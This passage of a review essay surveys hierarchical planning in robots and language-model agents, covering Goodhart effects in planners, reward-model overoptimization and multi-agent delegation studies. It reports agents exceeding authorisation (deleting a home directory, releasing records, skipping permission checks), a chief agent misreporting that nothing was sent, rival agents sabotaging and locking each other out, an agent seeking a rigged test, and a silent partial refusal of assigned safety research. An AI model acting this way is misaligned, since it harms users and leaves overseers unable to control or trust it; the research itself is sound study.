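where d is the cost limit. If the limit is 25 and the estimate is 40, the weight goes up, and it keeps rising until the planner chooses cheaper subgoals.

A robot may speed up too much on the way to a safe destination, so the controller has its own safety check during training. A world model predicts where the robot's movements will lead a few steps ahead, and the controller loses points if the predicted position is dangerous.

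With both checks, a four-legged robot reached the goal of a C-shaped maze in 88% of runs, at an average cost of 15.2 against a limit of 25. The spread around that average was 17.3, which suggests that some runs went over the limit. Several safe-learning methods without a hierarchy kept the cost below the limit but never reached the goal, mainly because the robot stood still. In a harder, W-shaped maze, the hierarchical robot succeeded in 35% of runs at an average cost of 183, just under the limit of 200. Runs in these mazes last at most 500 steps, so a robot could count as safe after spending more than a third of its time in the danger zone.

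When Gorbov and colleagues removed the controller's safety check but kept the planner's, the robot's safety penalties became more variable, because it could break the rules on its way to a safe subgoal. This supports LeCun's decision to put guardrails at every level, although the comparison covers only one maze and five training runs.

### Side effects missing from the plan

A planner can also fail because its model of a skill leaves out some of what the skill does. *LODGE* (Kienle, Arenz and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write high-level actions, each with its preconditions and effects, then breaks each action down into smaller ones until it reaches skills the robot already has.

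Suppose the only effect the list gives for "pick up the object" is that the robot is holding it. When the system works out the detailed steps, the robot opens a drawer, reaches in and closes its gripper. The drawer is now open and the gripper is closed, but the list includes neither change. If the next action requires an open gripper, the plan looks valid at the upper level but fails when the robot tries to carry it out.

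LODGE looks for such omissions by running the skills in a simulator and comparing the results with the list. It then has the language model correct the list and replans the affected steps. The closed gripper was fairly easy to add, but the drawer was harder because "pick up the object" did not mention one. Smaller language models often failed to make that kind of correction.

In tests with GPT-4.1 mini, LODGE solved 20 of 21 delivery problems and 13 of 24 household problems. A language model that planned without a simulator solved 1 delivery problem and 3 household problems. Most of the improvement came from the simulator. When the same language model could test its plans in the simulator, it solved 17 delivery problems and 13 household problems without writing a list of effects.

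LODGE can check only the facts for which engineers have written a test. If they have written a test for whether the drawer is open but not for whether a cup inside it has cracked, the simulator may show a perfect match even when the robot breaks the cup. LODGE also assumes that the system has complete information about the starting situation and that the same actions always have the same results, and both conditions are easier to meet in a simulator than in a real kitchen.

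### Do sound parts make a sound whole?

If engineers could prove that good parts always produce a good system, they would not have to test every combination of parts. Delgrange and colleagues prove a result of this kind for an agent that has to cross a series of rooms. They train a separate policy for leaving a room safely in each direction, estimate how likely each policy is to succeed, and use these estimates to calculate the best route. If a route passes through three rooms and the agent has a 90% chance of getting through each, its chance of completing the route is 0.9³, or about 73%.

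The calculation is correct only if the 90% still applies once the rooms are connected. A policy may do well from one entrance and badly from another, so the planner has to keep track of which door the agent came in through. The distribution of starting positions also shifts after training. Engineers choose where the agent starts in each room during training, but in use its starting position depends on how it left the previous room.

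Delgrange and colleagues plan with a simplified model of each room, and they prove a limit on how wrong the combined model can be:

error of the whole ≤ entry error + (κ / p) × average error of the rooms

The errors measure how far the models' predictions differ from what happens. The entry error concerns where the agent appears when it enters a room, and the room errors concern what happens inside. The number p is the smallest chance, over all the rooms, that the agent is still crossing a room after its next step, and κ reflects how much the starting positions in training differ from those in use.

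The proof assumes that the simplified models recognise every dangerous state and every target correctly, and that training covers the situations the agent will meet when it enters a room. Even then, the limit can be very loose. If training used the same entry positions that occur in use, but one of them is twice as common in use as it was in training, κ is 2 raised to the power of the number of states in the room. For a room with only 20 states, that is more than a million.

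The limit was too loose to be useful in the paper's own experiment. The estimated room errors were between 0.48 and 0.78, where 1 is the worst possible. The proof turns such an error into a limit on how far off the predicted score can be by dividing it by 1 − γ, which was 0.01, and by another number no greater than 1. The limit is therefore at least 48, but scores range from 0 to 1, so two scores can never differ by more than 1.

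The agents still did far better than the learner without a hierarchy. With three lives, they reached the target in 70% of runs on a map of nine rooms. The same policies worked on some larger maps without retraining, reaching the target in 57% of runs in 25 rooms with five lives. In 49 rooms with 47 adversaries, success fell to under 3%, even with seven lives. The model overestimated performance on every map. For nine rooms and three lives, it predicted a discounted score of 0.43, but the agents' actual score was about 0.01.

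Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks Embodied AI Security*, argue that in robots every layer can be correct and the whole still unsafe. They call this cross-layer misalignment. A typical robot has a language layer that interprets the request, a planning layer that finds a path and a control layer that moves the motors. Each has its own measure of success:

- The language layer picks the goal that best fits the request.
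- The planning layer picks the path with the lowest cost for that goal, usually in time, distance or energy.
- The control layer picks the motor commands that follow the path most accurately.

Suppose someone tells a robot, "Bring me the tea, but mind the baby on the rug." The language layer interprets the sentence correctly but passes on only the goal of putting the cup on the table by the sofa. The planning layer finds the shortest path that doesn't touch anything, and the control layer follows it perfectly. Although each layer has done its job, the robot carries the hot tea a few centimetres above the baby's head.

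The warning was lost at the first interface because a target position for a cup cannot encode it. Ma and colleagues call such interfaces lossy and point out that later layers cannot recover what an earlier one has discarded. A safety filter on the motors might not help, because the robot can carry out a dangerous plan using only movements the filter allows.

Ma and colleagues list four causes besides lost information. The layers may have different objectives, and physical risk is rarely one of them. They may express limits in incompatible ways, such as an instruction to "be careful", which is a matter of degree, and a fixed maximum force for a motor. They work at different speeds, so the baby may have crawled into the path since the language layer last checked. And a language model may interpret similar requests differently, or meet situations unlike those in its training. Danger can also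 build up over time. For example, a robot may place each box safely but build a stack that falls over.

This account is consistent with the proof about rooms, which relies on two conditions that the tea robot doesn't meet. Delgrange and colleagues assume that the planner and the policies share a definition of which states are dangerous, and their planner receives an estimate of how likely each policy is to avoid those states. The tea robot's layers are correct only by their own separate measures, none of which includes the distance between hot tea and a baby.

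The evidence in Ma and colleagues' survey comes mostly from other researchers' tests. In one of these, EARBench, language models often wrote plans that achieved the goal but involved hazards such as moving too fast or too close to people. Such tests show that the problem occurs, but not how often it would cause accidents in working robots.

Ma and colleagues discuss remedies including rules that apply at every layer, constant feedback between layers, and "safety contracts" that monitor the layers separately. They warn that these contracts are only as good as their design and are hard to apply in places that change quickly. For the tea robot, engineers could add a list of people to the language layer's message, with a minimum distance for each. That would protect the baby on the rug, but it wouldn't protect a dog asleep in the doorway unless the engineers had also included dogs.

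## Can a planner be misled by the parts it relies on?

A learned part can also mislead the planner above it by giving it wrong information. Because a plan's real results lie in the future, the planner compares plans using a world model's predictions and the scores of a critic or a reward model, which is a network that learns to predict how highly people would rate an outcome. If these parts make mistakes, a planner that correctly searches for the highest score may choose a plan because an error raised its score.

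### A part that believes and a part that acts

Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the problem with an agent made of two parts. One part's only goal is to hold accurate beliefs. The other part acts, and uses those beliefs to track how well it is doing. If the agent has to keep a house warm, the acting part can light the stove or hold a candle under the thermometer, and either may lead to the belief that the house is warm. If the acting part becomes much more capable than the believing part, it may find tricks that the believing part cannot detect.

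Demski and Garrabrant call this a straw design, and accept that treating the two parts as agents with their own goals isn't very realistic. They use it to introduce robustness to relative scale, which a design has if its safety does not depend on its parts being similarly powerful. Generative adversarial networks lack this property. One network produces images while another learns to tell them from real ones, and training can fail if one becomes too strong for the other to learn anything from it.

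In a design like LeCun's, a faster computer lets the actor compare a million plans instead of a thousand. Without new training, the world model and the critic are no more accurate than before, so the wider search is more likely to include a plan that they overrate. This can happen without any part of the system intending to deceive.

### Two ways to misjudge an unfamiliar plan

Byrnes separates two such mistakes using the Prosociality Score Model, his name for the frozen network that might give a near-perfect score to people on morphine and heroin. The network learned from video frames that people had rated, but it has to score whatever the robot's cameras show later. Similarly, the critic learned from costs the robot has already recorded, but it has to estimate the costs of plans the robot has never tried. The critic might predict the network's score perfectly when that score is wrong, or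 misjudge a plan that the network would have scored correctly.

Byrnes argues that mistakes on unfamiliar inputs matter more here because the robot's search acts as an adversary. Someone who edited films at random would rarely find the odd textures that fool the network, but a robot that keeps adjusting a film to raise the score the network gives it will move towards them. A system that could invent new technology would have an enormous range of plans to choose from, so even very rare errors in the critic might affect its choice.

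### The arithmetic of picking the best

Suppose a planner compares plans that are all worth 0, and the critic adds a random error to each plan's score. The errors follow a standard normal distribution, so about two thirds of them lie between −1 and 1. The highest-scoring of 10 plans will score about 1.5 on average, although it is worth no more than the others. With 1,000 plans, the top score averages about 3.2.

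If the true values vary as much as the errors, searching does help, but only half of the apparent gain is real:

| Plans compared | Best score if all plans are worth 0 | Best score if true values vary too | True value of that plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

More generally, when both are normal and independent, the real share of the gain is

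variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of errors)

If the errors have twice the standard deviation of the true values, their variance is four times as large and only a fifth of the apparent gain is real.

This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law. A planner that knows both variances can correct its expectations by shrinking every score, but if it shrinks them all by the same proportion, the same plan still comes first. Knowing more about the errors can improve the choice. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, the true values are standard normal and the error is always either +10 or −10. A score of 10.7 then almost certainly means a true value of 0.7, because the only alternative is 20.7, which is extremely unlikely. The accuracy of the correction depends on the planner's assumptions about the errors, and for complex problems the correction is often too hard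 to calculate.

Large errors are extremely rare in a normal distribution. Suppose instead that the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x², so that one plan in 10,000 has an error above 100. If a planner compares 10,000 plans with standard normal true values, the best plan has a true value of about 3.9. The largest error will probably be around 100, so the planner will usually choose the plan with that error, whether the plan is good or bad. The chosen plan's true value will be close to 0 on average, compared with about 2.7 if the errors had been standard normal.

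Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this result for heavy-tailed errors, in which extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. If V is the true value and X is an independent error with a sufficiently heavier tail, then

E[V | V + X ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞

Options that score above a very high threshold can be no better on average than options picked at random. But if the errors in the scores have light enough tails and the true values have no upper limit, their average true value keeps growing as the threshold rises.

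El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also find that the tail of the error determines whether further optimisation is useless or harmful. When Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models for language models, the scores looked light-tailed, which suggests that the errors were too. But their reassuring result requires errors to be independent of true values, and they say that real errors probably are not.

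### Early evidence

Researchers found this problem in model-based reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a world model and uses it to choose actions. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that engineers train the model to predict the next step but use it to earn rewards. In their experiments, better predictions did not always go with better control. For example, a robot's model may correctly predict thousands of steps on a flat floor but be wrong about the edge of the stairs.

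Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured a similar effect in language models. They used a "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained a proxy reward model to imitate it. As they optimised a language model against the proxy, the gold score first rose and then fell. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives the formula for this curve as

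R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where d measures how far the language model has moved from its original behaviour, and α and β depend on the reward model's size and training data. If α is 2 and β is 1, the true score peaks at 2.7 when d is 2.7 and is back to 0 when d reaches 7.4. Gao and colleagues also tried penalising the language model for moving away from its original behaviour, but this did not measurably improve the gold score at any given distance.

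### When the world model is wrong

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a world model as exploitable if it ranks one policy above another that is actually better. The paper proves that exploitation is essentially unavoidable when an agent can choose from a large enough set of policies. The proof shows only that a wrongly ranked pair exists, so the planner may never consider that pair, or the difference between the two policies may be tiny. The paper also derives a limit on how far ahead an agent can safely plan if small reversals are acceptable.

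Recent experiments show how often planners run into such errors. They use the kind of planning LeCun recommends, and he is a co-author of one of the papers. The world model turns camera images into lists of numbers and predicts how those numbers will change, and the planner looks for actions that bring the prediction close to a goal image. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) tested a planner that calculates which small changes to its actions would lower the predicted distance to the goal. On a maze task, the predicted distance fell but the real distance did not. A slower planner, which samples many plans and repeatedly searches near the best ones, had almost no gap between predicted and real distance.

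Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, found that the slower method can fail too. In their main test, an agent had to get through a door between two rooms. The planner sampled 300 plans, kept the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, sampled again near those, and repeated the process. Its plan worked in 56% of problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30, and 28% after 60, even though the predicted cost kept falling.

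Tian and colleagues also found that in round 10, 85% of the difference in predicted cost between two plans carried over to their real costs. By round 20 only 44% did, so the planner was choosing mostly on the model's errors. The model's predictions gave almost no warning, because a plan that would fail looked about as good and as realistic as one that would succeed.

Seven of 13 combinations of world model, task and planner ended up failing between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved at an earlier round. The other six failed at most 8%. Tian and colleagues traced the failures in the two-room task to faulty training data, in which the recorded positions showed the agent moving half as far as it did in the images. When they retrained the model on corrected positions, the success rate after 30 rounds rose to 82%.

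Replanning also helps. When each search stopped after 10 rounds and the agent could make a second plan after carrying out the first, it succeeded 88% of the time. LeCun's agent would replan after every few actions, so it could recover from many bad predictions, but it could not undo harm such as spilling tea on somebody.

### When the score is wrong

An accurate world model doesn't help if the planner scores outcomes incorrectly. *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) tested this by letting simulated robots plan with a perfect simulator and a learned reward model. In one task, a robot arm had to open a drawer. The planner started from a policy that copied demonstrations, generated 256 variations on its plan and gave more weight to those with higher scores. In a "hard" search, nearly all the weight went to the best-scoring plans.

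| How the robot chose its actions | Average true score | Runs in which the drawer opened |
|---|---|---|
| Copied policy, no search | 898 | 10 of 10 |
| Hard search, true reward | 1,090 | 10 of 10 |
| Gentle search, reward learned from 500 simulated judgements | 707 | 18 of 20 |
| Hard search, same learned reward | 504 | 11 of 20 |
| Gentle search, reward learned from 300 human judgements | 851 | 20 of 20 |
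| Hard search, same human-based reward | 216 | 0 of 20 |

The reward model based on human judgements agreed with people on 97% of the held-out comparisons, the highest rate of any model Bakshi and Bose trained. But people could not choose between the two clips in 55 of the 300 pairs. The planner compares many similar plans, so it depends on the reward model to rank close pairs like these. A reward model trained on 500 simulated judgements had 88% accuracy in the usual test, which gave no warning that its scores for the planner's own plans had a correlation of only 0.07 with their true values.

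Training the reward model on more judgements made search safe in the drawer task but not in a plate-sliding task. In a window-opening task, search helped no matter how few judgements the reward model had learned from.

A critic can also reward one kind of mistake while overall performance improves. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a robot policy to open the middle drawer, using a reward model that scores video. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of runs where the robot opened the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points. On a real robot arm, training with the reward model raised the rate of wrong-drawer failures from 8% to 24%, while training on the simulator's true signal raised it only to 10%.

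Most failed runs in this experiment made little progress and scored low, so a randomly chosen successful run outscored a randomly chosen failed one 85% of the time. When the failure was opening the wrong drawer, that fell to 54%, close to chance. Training therefore replaced low-scoring failures with successes and wrong-drawer failures. Luo and colleagues removed the effect by rescoring each run on video altered to show every object the instruction didn't mention in its original place.

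### Guardrails that depend on predictions

Even a hard guardrail cannot rule out dangers that the world model fails to predict. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how search affects such failures. A simulated robot generated several short action sequences, and a checking program predicted their results and picked the best sequence. The researchers deliberately added errors to the program's predictions.

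In one analysis, the program considered only actions it predicted to be safe. It still picked an action that broke a safety rule in 95 decisions when it chose among 5 candidates, and in 161 decisions when it chose among 75 candidates in the same situations. The extra candidates included more actions that were unsafe but looked safe and useful.

Search still helped slightly on average when the program weighed safety against progress. Choosing among 75 suggestions instead of taking the robot's first one reduced the share of runs with a violation from 10.3% to 9.1%. Accurate predictions would have reduced it to 4.5%, so the errors cancelled most of the safety benefit. Khattar and colleagues chose the errors themselves, so these figures do not show how often working robots would break safety rules.

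A learned model may also have no way to represent a danger. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, give the example of a robot truck whose leaking oil blocks the paths of a beaver and a raccoon. The planner can avoid this only if its model represents where the oil is. People who write a model by hand know what it includes, but people who use a learned model may not, so they may set goals that leave out important side effects. But a learned model with a large vocabulary might include side effects that nobody had thought of, which would let the planner avoid them.

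### What helps

Engineers can train several critics and subtract points from plans the critics disagree on, a form of pessimism that treats uncertain plans as worse than they look. In the drawer task, this raised the true score under hard search from 504 to 801 when the critics had learned from simulated judgements, but only from 216 to 261 when they had learned from human ones. Critics that learn from the same judgements tend to make the same mistakes, and Bakshi and Bose found that the critics' disagreement understated the true spread of errors by a factor of up to 2.8. Tian and colleagues had more success with five world models, which raised the success rate in the two-room task from 39% to 61%.

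Another approach is to search less hard. Demski and Garrabrant describe a quantilizer, which picks at random from the top fraction f of a trusted set of options. If the average error in that set is at most c, the quantilizer will overestimate its choice by at most c/f on average. With an average error of 0.1, the limit on the expected overestimate is 1 when picking from the top 10% and rises to 10 when picking from the top 1%. But designers still need to find a set they can trust, and will be tempted to reduce f because shrinking it may keep improving performance until the system suddenly fails.

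Bakshi and Bose prove a related limit for a planner that chooses among N plans:

|true gain − apparent gain| ≤ σ × √(N/k − 1)

Here σ is the spread of the critic's errors across the plans, and the planner picks at random from the k plans with the highest scores. With 256 plans, the square root is about 16 if the planner always takes the best one. Picking from the best 64 lowers it to 1.7, which makes the worst possible error about nine times smaller.

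To use this limit, engineers need to estimate the critic's errors on the planner's own plans. Bakshi and Bose checked how the critic ranked 100 pairs of these plans, then set the strength of the search accordingly. With the search limited this way, the robot succeeded in every run of the drawer and plate tasks, but it scored only 86% to 94% of what it scored by following the copied policy without any search. Stopping a search early also has limits. In Tian and colleagues' two-room task, even stopping at the best round gave only 56% success.

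Engineers can also retrain the learned part on the plans that the planner actually produces. When Bakshi and Bose spent half of their 500 judgements on the planner's own attempts, the score under hard search in the drawer task rose from 504 to 834. Combined with pessimism, it reached 975, more than the copied policy. But when Agrawal and colleagues retrained a world model on the real results of their planner's plans, it helped in only one of three tasks:

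| Task | Original model | Retrained on the planner's plans | Trained on worst-case changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 68% | 88% | 98% |
| Two rooms | 80% | 80% | 96% |
| Pushing a block | 76% | 76% | 92% |

The last column shows a different method that trains the model on small changes to its inputs, chosen to make its predictions as wrong as possible. Agrawal and colleagues think it worked better because their planner follows the model's response to small changes in actions, and more data alone did not make that response smoother.

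Tian and colleagues left the world model unchanged and added a small network that infers which actions would have produced the predicted states. The planner then penalises plans whose actions differ from the inferred ones. This raised success in the two-room task from 39% to 76%, close to the 82% achieved by correcting the training data. It did not significantly help planners that rarely lost a working plan.

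Any check on a critic also needs a source of truth that does not share the critic's mistakes. Bakshi and Bose mostly ranked their 100 test pairs by true score, which is not available outside a simulator. When one of them ranked the pairs by eye to test a critic trained on that person's own judgements, the planner relied too heavily on the critic and the drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs. When the other ranked the pairs, the planner barely searched and the drawer opened in every run.

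## What happens when language-model agents delegate to subagents?

When an orchestrator briefs its subagents in writing, it must include the user's limits in the same text as the subgoals. In July 2026, a user asked a coding agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to clean up one project folder, and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory. *MASDRIFT* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recounts the incident and notes that the agent had full access to the file system, which the user's request had never authorised. Its tests measure how often delegation leads agents to exceed what the user authorised when nobody is attacking the system and every agent is trying to do its job.

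### How a restriction disappears

One test takes place in a clinic, where a primary school has asked for a pupil's immunisation record. The user tells the system to check that the guardian's consent covers the request, find the record and prepare a packet for a nurse to review before anything goes to the school. A chief agent running on Sol directs two supervisors, each of which directs two workers. The supervisors and workers run on GPT-5.4 Nano, a cheaper and weaker model.

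On one side of this hierarchy, the task went through two handoffs:

1. The chief told the first supervisor to get the packet ready for the nurse and not to release anything to the school. The goal and the restriction were both intact.
2. The first supervisor sent its two workers an empty message. They could still work out the goal from their subtasks, but nothing they received mentioned the restriction. One worker wrote a plan that ended with "transmit to school" and sent the record. The other worker then sent it too.

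The chief had given the second supervisor the same restriction, and that branch stopped at the draft and asked the user what to do. But in its final report, the chief said that nothing had gone to the school, so the user had no reason to look for a mistake.

The goal survived because workers can't do anything without it. If it had disappeared, the work would have stopped and another agent might have noticed. But losing a prohibition doesn't interrupt the work, and may even make it go more smoothly.

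A longer brief does not necessarily help. In another test, a doctor wanted a draft cardiology note to sign before it went to the colleague who had referred the patient. In a brief of about 1,700 characters to one supervisor, the chief asked for a note marked for the doctor's signature but never said not to send it. Three workers each sent the unsigned note to the referring doctor, released it to the patient and filed it in an outside record system.

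### Hierarchies finish more work and overstep more

Xu and colleagues wrote 600 office tasks in eight fields, including finance, healthcare and law. Each task has about four required steps and three reserved actions, which the user wants to approve first. The agents have tools for both, so an agent that has to draft a referral letter, for example, can also fax it. Almost all the reserved actions are irreversible.

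The researchers gave the same tasks to single agents, to groups of two, four or eight equal peers, and to hierarchies with one, two or three levels of supervisors. The averages for five models were:

| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Tasks with an unauthorised action |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 85.1% | 0.4% |
| Two peers | 87.0% | 0.8% |
| Eight peers | 85.7% | 0.6% |
| One level of supervisors | 93.9% | 2.7% |
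| Two levels | 98.1% | 11.7% |
| Three levels | 98.6% | 19.8% |

The third level of supervisors raised the completion rate by half a percentage point and the rate of unauthorised action by eight points. Xu and colleagues attribute the increase in unauthorised action to the supervisors, who restate the user's request before it reaches an agent with tools. The number of workers does not explain it, because the three-level hierarchy and the largest peer group both have eight workers.

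Deeper hierarchies also make far more tool calls, which gives them more chances to overstep. Gemini 3.1 Pro made about 5 tool calls per task when it worked alone and about 50 in a three-level hierarchy. The hierarchy took an unauthorised action in 23% of tasks. If every call carried the same risk, the agent working alone should have overstepped in nearly 3% of tasks, or about 17 of the 600, but it never did. The extra calls therefore probably explain some of the increase, but not all.

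### Losing a restriction and breaking one

A language model acting as a judge read the messages between agents and decided whether the restriction had become weaker or vanished by the time it reached the agents doing the work. Averaged over the four kinds of hierarchy in the study, which included one with specialised roles, the results for four teams were:

| Team | Restriction weakened or lost | Unauthorised action |
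|---|---|---|
| Sol throughout | 46.5% | 1.0% |
| Sol leading Nano | 50.9% | 24.9% |
| Nano throughout | 1.7% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro throughout | 1.6% | 14.3% |

Sol dropped or softened the restriction in about half of the tasks it led, usually in its first message. This did little damage when its subagents also ran on Sol, because they rarely took a reserved action even if nobody had told them not to. A company that tested only Sol would see a rate of about 1%, but Nano workers under the same kind of leader took reserved actions far more often. Companies have a financial reason to build this kind of mixed team, since a strong model directing cheap ones costs less than a team of strong ones.

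The Gemini and Nano teams don't fit this account. Gemini's agents took unauthorised actions in 14.3% of tasks, but the judge found a weakened restriction in only 1.6%. So in most of the tasks where the agents overstepped, the restriction had apparently reached the workers and they broke it anyway. The judge misses some cases, but it caught 83% of those that human raters marked in a sample, so its mistakes are unlikely to explain such a large difference. Better handoffs would help the mixed team much more than the Gemini team.

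### Checking actions against the original request

Xu and colleagues tried two defences. In both, a separate agent reads the user's request and writes a rule for every tool that allows immediate use, requires the user's approval first, or forbids use. A program then checks each tool call against the rules.

The defences differ in where they keep the rules while the agents work. One keeps them outside the team and checks every call against the user's own request. Averaged over peer groups and hierarchies, this defence reduced the Sol-and-Nano team's rate of unauthorised action from 12.5% to 2.0%, but its completion rate also fell, from 94.2% to 89.7%. The experiment automatically approved every action that needed the user's confirmation. When the researchers replayed the runs with every confirmation refused, the rate of unauthorised action fell from 2.0% to zero.

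The other defence passes the rules down the hierarchy with the task, and each agent may tighten but not loosen them. This stopped almost every unauthorised action but reduced the same team's completion rate to 57.9%. The supervisors could not predict which tools their workers would need, so they forbade too many. Across all the teams, keeping the rules outside lowered the completion rate by an average of 1.6 points.

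Rules about tools need to cover what an agent sends as well as which tool it uses. In one test, the user wanted to review an audit of a customer-support queue before anyone outside was notified. Agents told an external compliance office which tickets contained a social security number, a card number or health information. Even if the user had agreed to notify that office, what the messages contained could still have been a breach.

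### When a role's aim takes over

An agent with a complete brief can also lose sight of the task. Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, describe goal drift, in which a temporary subgoal comes to dominate the overall goal. In their example, a single agent's first search finds the actress whose name it needs for the next step, but the agent then runs three more searches about the same film. Each is a reasonable way to learn about the film, but doing so no longer helps with the task.

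In a team, the drift can come from an agent's role. A verifier is meant to keep out wrong answers, which it can do by rejecting nearly everything. In another of the paper's examples, the verifier repeatedly rejects answers that already meet the requirements and sends the searchers back for more, which can turn a successful run into a failure. This is a delegation gap like the one in the two-door problem, because the verifier's subgoal doesn't account for the extra work each rejection creates for the rest of the team.

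Shen, Gong and colleagues address this with a steering agent, a further language model that watches the others work. At each update it makes a quick yes-or-no estimate of whether stepping in could change the outcome. If the estimate is high enough, it reasons at greater length and writes an intervention. To train it, the researchers return to points in earlier runs, try several interventions at each and compare the results with leaving the system alone. The importance of a point s is

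q(s) = (1/G) × Σⱼ |Rⱼ − b|

where G is the number of interventions, Rⱼ is the average result after intervention j, and b is the average result without one. Suppose a run has a 40% chance of success if left alone, and three possible interventions would change this to 70%, 40% and 10%. The average change is 20 percentage points, so the steering agent should learn that this moment matters, even though the interventions don't help on average. A separate part of the training rewards it for choosing the intervention that leads to 70%.

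On seven sets of questions that required searching, an untrained steering agent improved a single agent's score by 1.84 points. Training raised the gain to 6.66 points with about one intervention per task, and to 17.11 points when the steering agent intervened as often as possible. In a team with five roles, the untrained version reduced performance, while the trained one improved it by 5.34 points.

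These gains show that an outside agent that sees the whole task can rescue some runs, but not how many of the failures came from goal drift, because the agent may also help by supplying ideas the team lacked. The training reward measures task success, so it doesn't specifically train a steering agent to protect restrictions that the reward leaves out.

### Are teams less aligned than their members?

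Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether several well-behaved agents would catch one another's mistakes. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, a study done at Anthropic, they gave the same work to one agent and to teams of agents running on the same model.

Ten of their 12 scenarios involve a consultancy whose agents email one another and write a proposal for a client. Each is based on a case in which a US federal agency took action against a company. In one, a regional bank wants to increase its market share and profits, which the lender Countrywide Financial had allegedly done through discriminatory lending. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers gave the single agent a list of the team's roles and told it to simulate a discussion among them.

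The other two scenarios involve writing software. A news service wants to recommend the 50 articles that will attract the most views, but articles containing misinformation tend to attract more views in the data. A hospital wants to spend less on patients who may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one.

The researchers scored each result from 0 to 1 for business success and for ethics. In the consultancy, ethics meant following the principles in Claude's constitution. In the software tasks, it meant recommending less misinformation or missing fewer cases of sepsis. With Claude Opus 4.1, consultancy teams scored 0.55 higher than single agents on business and 0.48 lower on ethics. The differences in the software tasks were smaller but in the same direction.

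Single agents refused to write a proposal more often than teams did, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score, but this explained only 22% of the gap in ethics scores. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which came from teams also scored the single agents' work higher for ethics, with an average of 0.72 against 0.38 for the teams'.

Shen, Zhu and colleagues draw two likely explanations from the transcripts. One is that dividing the work narrows what each agent considers. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those that only prepared financial projections or searched the web did not. In the news task, most single agents combined a language model's predictions with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for sensational headlines, but most teams used only the predictions.

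The other explanation is that objections did not spread. When consultancy agents raised concerns, others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them, so the final proposal came from the agents who had not objected. In one run of the news task, an agent asked a colleague to approve a method that would maximise misinformation. The colleague had written a more balanced method, but approved the request without mentioning the conflict. In the experiments, simple forms of review did not close the gap.

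The gap also depends on the model. When the researchers repeated the work with the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the difference between teams and single agents in ethics score nearly disappeared in two settings and did not change in the third:

| Setting | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.48 | −0.05 |
| News recommendations | −0.14 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.15 | −0.01 |

Claude Sonnet 4 showed large gaps between single agents and teams, but OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did not, because its single agents also scored poorly on ethics. The study therefore shows that good behaviour in a single agent does not guarantee good behaviour in a team, but not that teams are generally worse. Structure made little difference across 90 consultancies with different sizes, roles and patterns of contact, whereas depth mattered a great deal in the tests by Xu and colleagues. The two studies measure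 different things, since a consultancy can write an unethical proposal without breaking any explicit instruction.

### Agents with incompatible tasks

The agents in the consultancies and the clinic shared a goal. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three agents running on the same model had incompatible goals. Each had to rewrite the same piece of server software in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic based the experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use.

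With every model Anthropic tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly found and shut down rival programs, and disguised their own programs so the others would leave them alone. Some conflicts ended when one agent locked the rest out. In others, the agents worked out that they had received conflicting instructions, cleaned up the damage, and asked a person to decide.

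The outcome depended heavily on the model. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce, while most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Agents running on the most capable models often locked out their rivals before agreeing to a truce, so greater ability did not always make agents less aggressive.

A truce between agents may not be what their users want either. In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents agreed to a contest to see which version of the software ran best, and the losers gave up the tasks their users had assigned. The agent working in Rust looked for a test that would seem neutral but that Rust would probably win.

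Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 describes related failures at the company. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), an employee gave an agent an open-ended task that involved starting more agents on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the new agents skipped the usual permission checks, and nobody was monitoring them. The company found out after an agent deleted a number of other jobs, apparently by accident.

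In another episode, researchers running a controlled safety experiment asked Claude to find new kinds of training data that would make a model misaligned. Claude improved existing methods but would not invent new ones. The researchers learned of these refusals only three days later, when somebody read the notebook that recorded the work. Mowshowitz thinks it may be reasonable for Claude to refuse such a request, since the results could also do harm, but he thinks it should be free to refuse openly. An orchestrator would have the same difficulty if a subagent did only part of a task and didn't make this clear in its report.

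### Telling the causes apart

Lost information, conflicting roles and the model's dispositions can all produce the same bad result, but each needs a different fix. Engineers can check whether lost information is the cause by restoring the missing text and changing nothing else. The clinic test came close to this experiment by accident. Both branches ran on Nano, and the one that received the restriction obeyed it.

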